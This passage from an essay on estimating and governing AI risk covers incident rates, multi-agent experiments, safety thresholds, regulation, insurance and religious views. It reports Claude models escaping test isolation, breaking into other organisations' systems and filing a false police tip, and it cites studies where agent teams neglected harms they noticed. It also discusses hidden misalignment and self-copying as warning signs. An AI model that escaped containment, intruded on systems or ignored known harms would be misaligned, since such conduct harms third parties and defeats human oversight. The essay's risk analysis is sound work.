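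A trial on a copy of the police page would probably have exposed the gap in the instructions, if anyone had thought to include such a page. The break-in at Hugging Face was harder to predict, because nobody can test for a specific flaw they don't know about. But researchers had worried for years that AI systems might escape from test environments, so testers could have assumed that the isolation would fail and limited what a model could reach afterwards, without knowing which flaw it would use.

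These incidents are hard to turn into a failure rate. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It had overlooked another set of runs, which contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, so in most of them Claude probably had no chance to do anything similar. All four incidents also occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built, so they are closer to a single failure than to four independent events.

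### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly run AI agents in teams, which adds interactions that nobody planned. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks with two conflicting goals to see which goal the agents would sacrifice. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching enough of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

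In each team, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. On the sepsis task, teams using Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, wrote programs that caught far fewer cases than a single agent's did, a gap of 59 percentage points. With Sonnet 4.6 the gap was about 1 point. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who tested only single agents would have missed these gaps, and one who tested teams only on the sepsis task would have ranked the models wrongly for the news task.

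Most of the gap on the sepsis task seems to come from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program or to fix a harm they had noticed. When the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the average gap shrank from 24 points to about 4. This explanation worked less well on the news task.

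The most reliable remedy was to write down safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help.

These results don't show that teams are always more dangerous. The researchers made the goals incompatible on purpose, and a program that missed more sepsis cases also cost less to run. On ten consulting tasks, most models showed smaller gaps. All the models came from one company.

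Agents that work for different people can also do badly as a group. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated users whose requests competed for a shared resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared having one agent serve everyone with giving each user their own agent. Users as a group did worse with separate agents in all four settings. With the shared computing budget, teams using Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a single coordinating agent. Many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

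Some findings would have been hard to guess. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message each other succeeded about 70% of the time, while those that could communicate only through shared notes and the calendar succeeded 81% of the time. With firmer instructions about urgent patients, the messaging teams succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinating agent.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns that harmless quirks in individual agents might compound into bad results for everyone. Tests can reveal such effects, as the paper's experiments did, but only if testers run the agents together. Testers cannot try every combination of models, tools and users that will occur in practice.

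### Estimating the chance of a surprise

Statisticians can estimate how often surprises will occur without knowing what they will be. Alan Turing found a way to do this while breaking codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a database holds 1,000 AI incidents sorted into kinds, and 60 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate is:

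chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ one-off incidents / all incidents = 60 / 1,000 = 6%

An incident picked at random from the 1,000 in the database has a 6% chance of being the only one of its kind. Such an incident would have surprised someone who had seen only the other 999. If incidents keep arriving in the same way, the next one should be a surprise about 6% of the time.

The estimate depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. If the analyst merges similar kinds until only ten one-offs remain, the estimate falls to 1%, although the incidents are the same. Jackson and colleagues note that a large MIT catalogue of AI risks contains many overlapping entries, so analysts could easily disagree about what counts as new.

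The 6% also doesn't measure how bad a new kind of incident would be. One might be a wrong restaurant booking and another a break-in at a hospital. AI companies also release new models every few months, so the pattern of incidents may change. An analyst can check for this by using the first 500 incidents to predict how many of the next 500 will be of kinds not yet seen. If the actual number is much higher than predicted, past incidents are a poor guide to future ones. Even a complete record of incidents could not include human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

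Analysts can also estimate how many incidents their searches have missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one search finds 20 incidents, another finds 30, and 15 appear in both. The second search found 15 of the first search's 20, or 75%. If it found 75% of all incidents, there are about 40 in total (30 / 0.75). The two searches found 35 different incidents, so both missed about five. This works only if the searches are independent. If both use the same AI model, and it misses the same kind of incident each time, the estimate will be too low.

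### Harm without an incident

Some harms would never enter a database because they happen too gradually. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any attack or sudden takeover by AI. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose much of their bargaining power. A state that lives on oil revenue can already give less weight to its citizens' interests because it depends less on their taxes.

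Each step may look attractive at the time, since a company that keeps human managers could lose business to one that does not. Losses of power can also reinforce each other, because people with less economic power find it harder to defend their political power.

People could resist by voting, by owning shares in the companies that profit, or by asking trustworthy AI systems to warn them. Whether this would be enough depends on how long institutions keep responding to people they no longer need. There are few historical cases to learn from, and Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives rather than from a calculation.

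An event tree is a poor fit for this kind of harm because it starts from a first failure, and there may not be one. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method covers diffuse risks that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Fixed limits can also miss slow change. If people hand 5% of their remaining decisions to AI every year, they will keep only about 21% of them after 30 years without ever exceeding a limit of 10% a year. Analysts could track wages as a share of national income, for example, but they would still have to guess the point at which the loss becomes permanent.

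The philosopher Michael Davis, whose work Mitcham describes, thinks engineers can plan only two or three generations ahead, because their projects need competent engineers to look after them. Gradual disempowerment could shorten that period if fewer people learn to do the work AI has taken over.

### Monitoring and reversibility

Collingridge answered his own dilemma by favouring decisions that people can easily correct. A company has less need to predict a harm if it can notice the harm early and undo it. Suppose a fault causes ten harmful actions a day. If the company finds the fault after one day, it has ten actions to undo, and if it finds it after 60 days, it has 600. If the fault spreads and the daily number doubles each week, it will cause about 3,800 a day by day 60. Monitoring can therefore replace prediction only when the company detects harm quickly compared with how fast the harm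 spreads.

After the false police tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It could do this because it controlled the tests, but a developer who has published a model for anyone to download cannot turn it off. Withdrawing a model that hospitals depend on could also harm patients. To be able to stop using it safely, the hospitals would have to keep training and paying people who can do the work without AI. This costs money every year, and managers will be tempted to cut the spending if nothing goes wrong. Laws that require incident reports can help one company learn from another's failure, but they don't preserve the ability to stop using a model.

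Because extinction can't be corrected afterward, monitoring has to catch an earlier sign, such as an agent copying itself without permission, while people can still stop. Choosing the signs still requires predicting roughly how the disaster would unfold, but saying which signs would probably come first is easier than saying whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%. Monitoring fails if the disaster comes without warning, which was also the future in which staged release did badly.

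## What do AI companies and the law require in practice?

The leading AI companies have already chosen which signs of danger to watch for, and nearly all of these signs are abilities of the models. Under an "if-then" framework, a developer promises to add certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such frameworks, and 16 developers made similar commitments around a 2024 summit in Seoul.

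A capability threshold is the level of ability that triggers the safeguards. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation, not its result. Defenders of the frameworks can reply that a company can test an ability now but can only guess at other inputs, such as the number of attackers. Similarly, a city can require sprinklers in every building above a certain height without calculating each building's chance of fire, although whoever chose the height presumably considered the risk of fire.

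### Anthropic's biology threshold

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats its recent top models as having reached CB-1, although it isn't certain that they have.

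In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Teams had 16 hours for a demanding scientific task with the model's help. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier.

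However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited loosely relevant research and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed it. He calls such assessments "a function of vibes". The graders' estimate of the time needed without the model rose by almost 80% from one model to the next, but the decision stayed the same. Outsiders can't tell whether an estimate of 30 days or a feasibility score of 5 would have changed it.

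Mowshowitz also doubts that these tests would catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's verdict relies on the model's weaknesses, and he expects that someone will eventually find a way around them. That could happen after a release, without any new model. Steady progress on individual steps could also cause a sudden jump in the chance of completing a dangerous project. Suppose a project has ten steps that must all succeed. If a team using the model has a 50% chance at each step, it has a 0.1% chance of finishing. If later models raise the chance at each step to 90%, the chance of finishing is 35%, about 350 times higher. Testers who looked at the steps one at a time might not notice how quickly the overall danger was growing.

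Anthropic's evidence on the previous model, Mythos 5.1, was also mixed. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates each teamed up with a specialist in using language models and planned how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts on plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the experts' plans from the others, and the best non-expert team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. These results suggest that the model can replace scarce expertise, although the experts were not necessarily among the world's best and still noticed some technical problems that the model had missed.

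Anthropic asked weapons specialists to rate how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, the score for insights that few experts in the world could provide. Two of the three chemists compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it 0. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2 but criticises Anthropic's heavy reliance on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten people. It also expresses concern that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biology results, although the company had given outside testers access to the model for other risks.

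Anthropic has judged at least four models in a row to be below its CB-2 threshold. In June 2026 it called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than earlier ones, and in August it reworded the threshold. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording covers only models that substitute for scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help someone make a new weapon. The narrower wording tells testers more precisely what to look for. But because Anthropic redefined the threshold two months after a close call, outsiders have reason to wonder whether it would ever admit that a model had crossed it.

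*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to several warning levels below the final threshold. With only a final threshold, any missing skill is a reason to answer "not crossed". With lower levels as well, partial evidence would be a reason to add safeguards, and a company would have to justify not adding them. This would work well if ability rose slowly, but it would help less with a sudden jump, which could pass several levels between tests.

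Anthropic already restricts access to its strongest models' biology skills, which made the verdict on Mythos 5.2 less important. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards and that organisations must apply to use Mythos. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* credits the if-then framework with pushing the company to build better safeguards of this kind.

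Safeguards help only when they are switched on, however. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. The danger was probably limited, because contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public. But an event tree for biological misuse would need to include the probability that the filter is off, which a capability test can't measure.

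### Limits on risk

A risk threshold limits the probability or expected size of the harm itself. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies should use these limits to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions. They reason that harm is what people care about, but estimates of it are still too unreliable to base release decisions on.

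For example, using invented numbers, a company might decide that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a major biological attack. Its analysts expect two groups a year to seek the model's help with such an attack, and they think safeguards will stop 99% of these attempts, leaving 0.02 a year. To stay within the limit, each remaining attempt must have less than a 0.5% chance of success, because 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001. The company then asks experts which test results would indicate a 0.5% chance and sets its capability threshold there.

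This procedure would answer Mowshowitz's question about which number triggers the threshold. That number depends heavily on the safeguards. If they stop only 90% of attempts, the highest acceptable chance of success falls to 0.05%, so the company would have to act at a much lower level of ability. The weak point is the experts' guess linking test results to success, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Koessler and her colleagues expect risk thresholds to be used more directly if estimates improve, and they consider governments the most legitimate bodies to set them.

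As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have published a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe. Some frameworks contain other numbers. OpenAI's 2025 framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no limit on its probability. In the same year, xAI set a target failure rate for a safeguard, under which its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in a test.

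One test in Anthropic's threshold for automated research is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own AI progress. Mowshowitz says that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagrees. The estimates fall on both sides of a doubling, so having a numerical threshold did not settle the argument, but it does let outsiders see how close the decision was.

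Companies have a further reason to avoid risk thresholds. A developer that accepted a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing thousands of people would have to defend that figure to the public, and perhaps in court. A company that uses a capability threshold still accepts some risk, but doesn't have to state how much.

### Safety cases

Some researchers want AI developers to write safety cases. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. It supports its main claim with smaller claims, and supports each of those with evidence. Operators of British offshore oil platforms have had to write safety cases since the early 1990s.

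Suppose a safety case needs ten claims to be true, and the developer is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, the confidence in the whole argument is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904

So if the developer is 99% confident in each of ten claims, it can be only about 90% confident that all ten are true. To be 99% confident in all ten, it would need to be about 99.9% confident in each. With a hundred claims at 99% each, its overall confidence would be only about 37%.

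Whether the ten 1% doubts are independent makes little difference to the 90% figure. They add up to 10% if they never overlap and 1% if they overlap completely, so confidence in the whole argument must lie between 90% and 99%. The formula by Ord and colleagues shows that a 10% doubt about the argument does not mean a 10% chance of disaster.

Independence matters far more when a developer gives several arguments for the same claim. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour in general and is unknown to Anthropic. Anthropic supports this with four arguments, based on its earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its tests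 of them. From each argument alone, Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Suppose you start at even odds, and each of four such arguments alone would lower the probability of hidden misalignment to 20%. Each one then divides the odds by four. If the arguments are independent, together they divide the odds by 256, and the probability falls to 0.4%, which might be called "very unlikely." But if all four depend on the same assumption, for instance that a misaligned model would have shown signs of it by now, the probability could stay close to 20%, which is too high for that description.

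Another of the eight claims is that Anthropic's list of threats is good enough. The whole argument depends on this claim, and critics of the Reactor Safety Study disputed the equivalent claim about nuclear power.

Anthropic also states its overall conclusion in words rather than numbers. In 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. Readers can't tell from these ratings whether the company thinks the risk has grown by a tenth or a hundredfold.

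Stephen Barrett, Philip Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on such judgements in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They studied an argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous in cyberattacks. They found it hard to state their confidence as a number, but trying to do so exposed weak points in the argument. To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they had language models act as a panel of experts who rate the lowest-level claims, compare reasons and revise their answers. This panel has the same limitation as SaferAI's simulated experts. They also proposed a way to decide which possible objections to investigate first.

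Touzet and colleagues add that a safety case can't replace a risk model, because a safety case isn't meant to cover every scenario or to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They want developers to use risk models as evidence in safety cases. A developer who skips the risk model can argue that a system is "safe enough" without saying how safe it is.

### What the law asks

Lawmakers have mostly turned the companies' own practice into a duty.

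| Law or agreement | Timing | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
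| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Have independent audits every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Agreed in September 2026, voluntary | Form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 |

The European Union comes closest to asking for a calculation. Developers can follow its Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign it promise to model how large-scale harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity, using methods at least as good as the "state of the art". But Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code does not define these methods, and that specialists do not agree on what they are. Companies may also express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of giving a range of probabilities and of damage in euros.

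The vague wording could become more demanding. If quantitative methods such as SaferAI's improve and several companies adopt them, regulators could argue that these methods have become the state of the art and that other companies must use them. For now, a developer can argue that expert ratings and capability tests are the best methods available.

California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law sets thresholds for the size of the harm but does not specify how probable it must be for the risk to count as "material", whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. Gradual disempowerment falls outside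 the definition because it involves no single incident, and a harm that nobody could have foreseen may fall outside it too.

Large developers in California can choose their own thresholds, but they must publish how they set them and how they assess their models. They can face a penalty if they break their own rules. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Courts would have had to decide how much risk is unreasonable, which might have led both sides to produce estimates of the risk. The final law instead requires disclosure, as California's does.

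Audits can make disclosure more reliable. An auditor with access to a company's records could check whether it ran the tests it reported and whether its filters were on, and might have found Anthropic's eleven-month gap sooner. But an auditor can't judge whether a company's risk is too high if no one has set a limit. For example, Reuters reported in December 2026 that the White House timetable requires six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to hire their auditors by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due.

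Touzet and colleagues propose stricter rules, closer to those for nuclear plants and aircraft. Developers would have to model the risk scenario by scenario, independent experts would check the models, and regulators would compare the results with preset limits before allowing a release. None of the measures in the table requires all of this. One argument for waiting to require it is that today's estimates are too uncertain to decide whether a product may be sold. But companies arguably have little reason to pay for better estimates while nobody asks for them.

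### What insurers will cover

Insurers provide an outside test of whether anyone can calculate these risks, because they lose money when they charge too little. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would have applied to almost any use of AI by the customer. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard generative AI exclusions written by Verisk, which drafts policy wording for much of the American industry.

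Insurers gave two reasons. They can't see why a language model produces a particular output, which makes its mistakes hard to predict, and a single fault could cause many claims at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a failure that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss from an AI agent. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and almost never more than 130. It can charge each company a little over $10,000 and make a steady profit. Now suppose all the companies use the same model, and there is a 1% chance per year of a fault that hits them all. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but in most years the insurer pays nothing, and about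 once a century it owes $10 billion, which may bankrupt it. The insurer might therefore refuse to sell the cover even if it knew the probability exactly.

Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re has offered it since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla tests a customer's AI model first, and the policy pays if the model's performance later falls well below its initial level and causes a loss. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, checks AI agents against its own safety standard before insuring them. These companies cover failures common enough to measure, and they limit how much they will pay.

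Insurers think they can price ordinary mistakes by a system they have tested, but many doubt that they can price a fault that affects thousands of customers. Their prices contain almost no information about the risk of extinction, because no one would be left to make a claim. A refusal to insure also doesn't prove that a danger is large. After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism in the United States, and the government agreed to share the losses so that they would start again. In 1957, when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major nuclear accident, Congress capped the industry's liability and promised public money. Rasmussen's team published its estimate of how likely such an accident was 18 years later.

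## What do religious critics say about calculating AI risk?

Insurers and regulators mostly want to know how large a loss from AI could be and who would pay for it. Many religious writers also worry about the size of the danger, but some object to the habit of calculating too, or point to harm that AI does while working as its makers intended. Cutting the chance of a disaster to almost nothing would therefore satisfy only some of these critics.

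| What the critic objects to | Example | Would a much lower probability help? |
|---|---|---|
| The size of the risk | Developers could lose control of an AI system | Yes, if the critic trusts the estimate |
| The act of calculating | People start to believe they can master the future | No |
| Harm when nothing fails | A weapon correctly identifies an enemy soldier and kills him without any person deciding to | No |

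### How seriously to take extinction

The Catholic Church addressed existential risk in *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI that two Vatican departments issued with Pope Francis's approval. In a discussion of weapons, the Vatican reasons that it is a small step from machines that can kill precisely on their own to machines that can destroy on a large scale. It says that a threat to the survival of whole regions, or of humanity, "demands serious attention", but it considers misuse by people with malicious intentions more pressing.

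The Vatican gives no probability for either the misuse of AI or human extinction from it. It bases its concern about misuse on the atrocities people have already committed, which is better evidence than anyone has about extinction. But the more immediate danger isn't always the larger one, and the two overlap because someone could deliberately use AI to make a weapon that kills everyone.

Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). He apparently never mentions catastrophic risk or AGI by name, although the Vatican had discussed existential risk and AGI 16 months earlier. The omission is only weak evidence that he thinks the danger is small. He writes that AI systems are grown more than designed, so their developers do not fully understand how they work or what they can do. He also writes that AI "needs to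 be disarmed", by which he means ending the race between rivals as well as renouncing war.

The omission shows that Leo's main criticisms of AI don't depend on the risk of extinction. It also leaves Catholics with little guidance on how to weigh a small chance of extinction against a nearly certain harm, such as the loss of many jobs.

*Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective* (Riedener, 2021) begins with the familiar utilitarian argument that even a tiny cut in existential risk is enormously valuable, because so many people could live in the future. Riedener argues that Christians can reach a similar conclusion without this argument, from the ideas of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas.

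On Aquinas's view, God gave humans natural purposes, including having and raising children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If people caused their own extinction, they would fail in every human purpose at once, with no second chance. They would also be guilty of pride, for overestimating their mastery of a technology and making a decision about life and death that belongs to God. And they would destroy the only physical creatures made in God's image, which no number of other animals could replace.

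These arguments are about why extinction would be terrible, not how small the chance of it must be before people may accept it. Aquinas thought that an action with a foreseen bad side effect could be permissible if the good it achieved was in proportion to the harm and could not be achieved another way. He also thought that someone who kills by accident after failing to take "due care" is in a sense guilty of homicide. Yet he wrote that harm that follows from an action only rarely and by accident does not make the action worse. Riedener replies that throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they kill a passer-by only 5% of the time. He would therefore interpret Aquinas using expected value, a concept that Aquinas lacked.

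So the argument again depends on probability. A careful driver also has some chance of killing a pedestrian, but few people think careful driving is wrong. Much of the difference between the driver and the example of the stones is how likely someone is to be killed.

Riedener regards the duty not to cause extinction as similar to the duty not to kill, so nobody can make up for neglecting it by giving more to the poor. Taken strictly, this duty would forbid any technology with the slightest chance of ending humanity, and it would face the same problem as the strong precautionary principle. Requiring "due care" avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide how much care is due. Riedener thinks that measures such as safety research would reduce a technology's benefits only slightly. That is plausible for research, but much less so for a long ban on advanced AI.

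His argument also has a gap that matters for AI, because it covers only cases in which humanity dies out before another intelligence replaces it. He leaves open whether a "more perfect form of reason" might make the universe better. The Vatican's note bases human worth on creation in God's image rather than on ability, and it denies that AI can think as people do. That view suggests that a more intelligent successor would not make up for the loss of humanity.

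### Trust in God and checking the brakes

Some Protestants are reassured by their belief that God governs the future. In 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a statement on AI signed by dozens of evangelical leaders. The signers said they did not fear the future, because nothing people create could thwart God's plan or supplant humanity. In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez sounded more worried when they asked President Trump to lead wisely on AI. They supported rapidly developing tools that cure diseases, but not autonomous machines smarter than humans that nobody knows how to control.

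If the 2019 statement is a forecast, it puts the probability that AI will replace humanity at zero. Under Bayes' theorem, no evidence can raise a probability of zero, so someone who held this view would have no reason to watch for warning signs. But the signatories may have meant it as an expression of hope, which is compatible with taking precautions.

Riedener illustrates this distinction with road accidents. A Christian may trust that whatever happens on the roads has a place in God's plan, but should still stop at red lights and check the brakes as carefully as anyone else. He also doubts that the Bible promises survival. After the flood in Genesis, God promises never again to destroy all life by water, but that promise doesn't cover other causes. The Book of Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before the end of the world.

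Dominic Roser, who has also written about Christianity and existential risk, suggests that faith warrants giving up some control. Riedener finds this position unstable because he thinks God's existence would justify either ordinary caution or none. For example, nobody thinks Christians can check their brakes half as often as atheists. That example is persuasive because people know what ordinary caution with brakes involves. There is no such standard for AI, so two equally devout people could disagree about what caution requires.

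Other theologians see something good in taking risks. Gregersen, in *Risk and Religion*, traces the idea of risk to the sailors, warriors and tradesmen of the Renaissance and defines it as danger plus venture. By this definition, building a powerful AI system is a risk because people choose to do it, while an asteroid is only a danger. Gregersen also objects to treating risk as just probability multiplied by harm, because what counts as harm depends on the observer. But an AI developer's venture could endanger everyone, unlike a merchant's voyage, which mostly endangered his own crew and cargo.

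### Calculation as a moral outlook

Paul Scherz is a Catholic theologian with a second doctorate in genetics and a member of a Vatican research group on AI, according to the Lumen Christi Institute's *Paul Scherz*. He became interested in risk when he noticed that geneticists were turning from curing diseases to predicting them. A customer of a DNA testing company may learn, for example, that her risk of colon cancer is 2% higher than normal. Some people can act on such results, and women with a high genetic risk of breast cancer sometimes have both breasts removed. But people who learn they have a raised risk of Alzheimer's disease can do little except worry, Scherz told Camosy in *‘Predictions of future danger’*.

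Scherz argues in *Tomorrow's Troubles* (2022) that calculating risks is a way of seeing the world as well as a tool. He starts with history, which Law & Liberty's *Analyzing Anxiety* summarises. Early Christian writers treated chance as part of God's providence and had no science of risk. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal worked out how to divide a gambler's pot when a game stops early, and applied similar reasoning to whether to believe in God. People gradually came to see every choice as a bet, and then to think that a responsible person must calculate. "To be rational now means to gamble," Scherz writes (quoted in Mark Brians, *Tomorrow's Troubles*, Reading Religion, 2023).

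Scherz then argues that this outlook makes people anxious. Someone who pictures life as a decision tree sees many possible futures, feels responsible for choosing the best one, and later wonders about the branches not taken. The tree doesn't show which goals are worth having, so people tend to pursue security for its own sake, and they can never have enough of it. Scherz takes the title of his book from the Sermon on the Mount, where Jesus tells his listeners not to worry about tomorrow. Curlin and Scherz (2023) warn in *Theological and Ethical Problems with Medicalizing Risk* that even the routine treatment of risks such as high cholesterol could become an idol.

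He next argues that companies and governments that rely on predictions have a reason to steer people, because predictions work better when people behave predictably. A video site does this when it arranges clips to keep someone watching. Efforts to reduce AI risk could have the same effect. If a government read everyone's conversations with chatbots, the calculated risk of a biological attack might fall, but everyone would lose some freedom, including people who never meant any harm.

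Scherz's alternative is prudence, which for Aquinas meant the virtue of judging well what to do in a particular case. A prudent person first asks what a decision is for. A hospital considering an AI system to sort emergency patients could calculate how many deaths the system would prevent. Scherz would also want the staff to discuss with patients and each other what kind of care the hospital exists to give. He would treat the calculation as "an aid to deliberation" that would not settle the matter by itself.

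He told Camosy that risk analysis has done tremendous good and is especially important when governments introduce new technologies. But he worries about overconfidence, which he thinks contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and about using these methods in private life. He says that by AI he means the ordinary algorithms behind social media and finance, not the conscious machines of science fiction. So his book doesn't argue against estimating the risk of extinction, although critics of such estimates could use some of its arguments.

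Parts of the argument are hard to test. People feared famine and plague long before Pascal, and a history of ideas is not enough to show that probability made them more anxious. Prudence also draws heavily on experience, and nobody has experience of human extinction, so a wise person has as little to draw on as a forecaster. Scherz's point about genetic tests is more convincing. A member of the public who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can do little about it, much like someone whose genetic test shows a high risk of Alzheimer's, but a government can act on the same figure.

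### Older rules for acting in doubt

Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist teachers thought about uncertain dangers long before AI, mostly without numbers. The Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law from about 200 CE, teaches that even a possible danger to life overrides the Sabbath. If a building collapses on the Sabbath, people must dig even if they don't know whether anyone is underneath or still alive. The Talmud adds that one does not follow the majority when saving lives, so rescuers may not give up just because they are unlikely to find a survivor.

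In the eighteenth century, Rabbi Yechezkel Landau of Prague limited this rule. He would allow doctors to perform an autopsy to learn how to treat an illness only if someone with the same illness already needed help, because otherwise a remote chance of saving a life could excuse almost anything. Philosophers worry about the same problem with tiny probabilities of saving vast numbers of people. Landau's limit is easy to apply to an autopsy, but it is harder to say whether a future AI disaster is more like the collapsed building or the patient who may never come.

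A well-known saying attributed to Muhammad advises a man to both tie up his camel and trust in God. The Muslim theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) discussed which precautions are compatible with such trust, sorting them by whether they work certainly, probably, or only in someone's imagination. He considered it foolishness, not trust, to refuse a means that certainly works, such as reaching out a hand for food. This rough scale of likelihood lets people compare precautions without assigning percentages.

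Islamic jurists hold that preventing harm comes before gaining benefits, which seems to favour caution about AI. But they also hold that people who face two harms should choose the lesser. If a ban on AI would also cause deaths, for example by delaying new medicines, a jurist would have to judge which harm is greater, and that depends partly on how likely each one is.

In an early Buddhist text, the Buddha teaches his son Rahula to examine each action before, during and after doing it. Rahula should first ask whether the action would harm himself or others. He should ask again while acting, and stop if he sees that it is doing harm. If it did harm, he should admit this afterwards and show restraint in future. The advice suits unintended consequences because it doesn't depend on people foreseeing everything. An AI company does something similar when it monitors a model after release.

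### Harm when nothing fails

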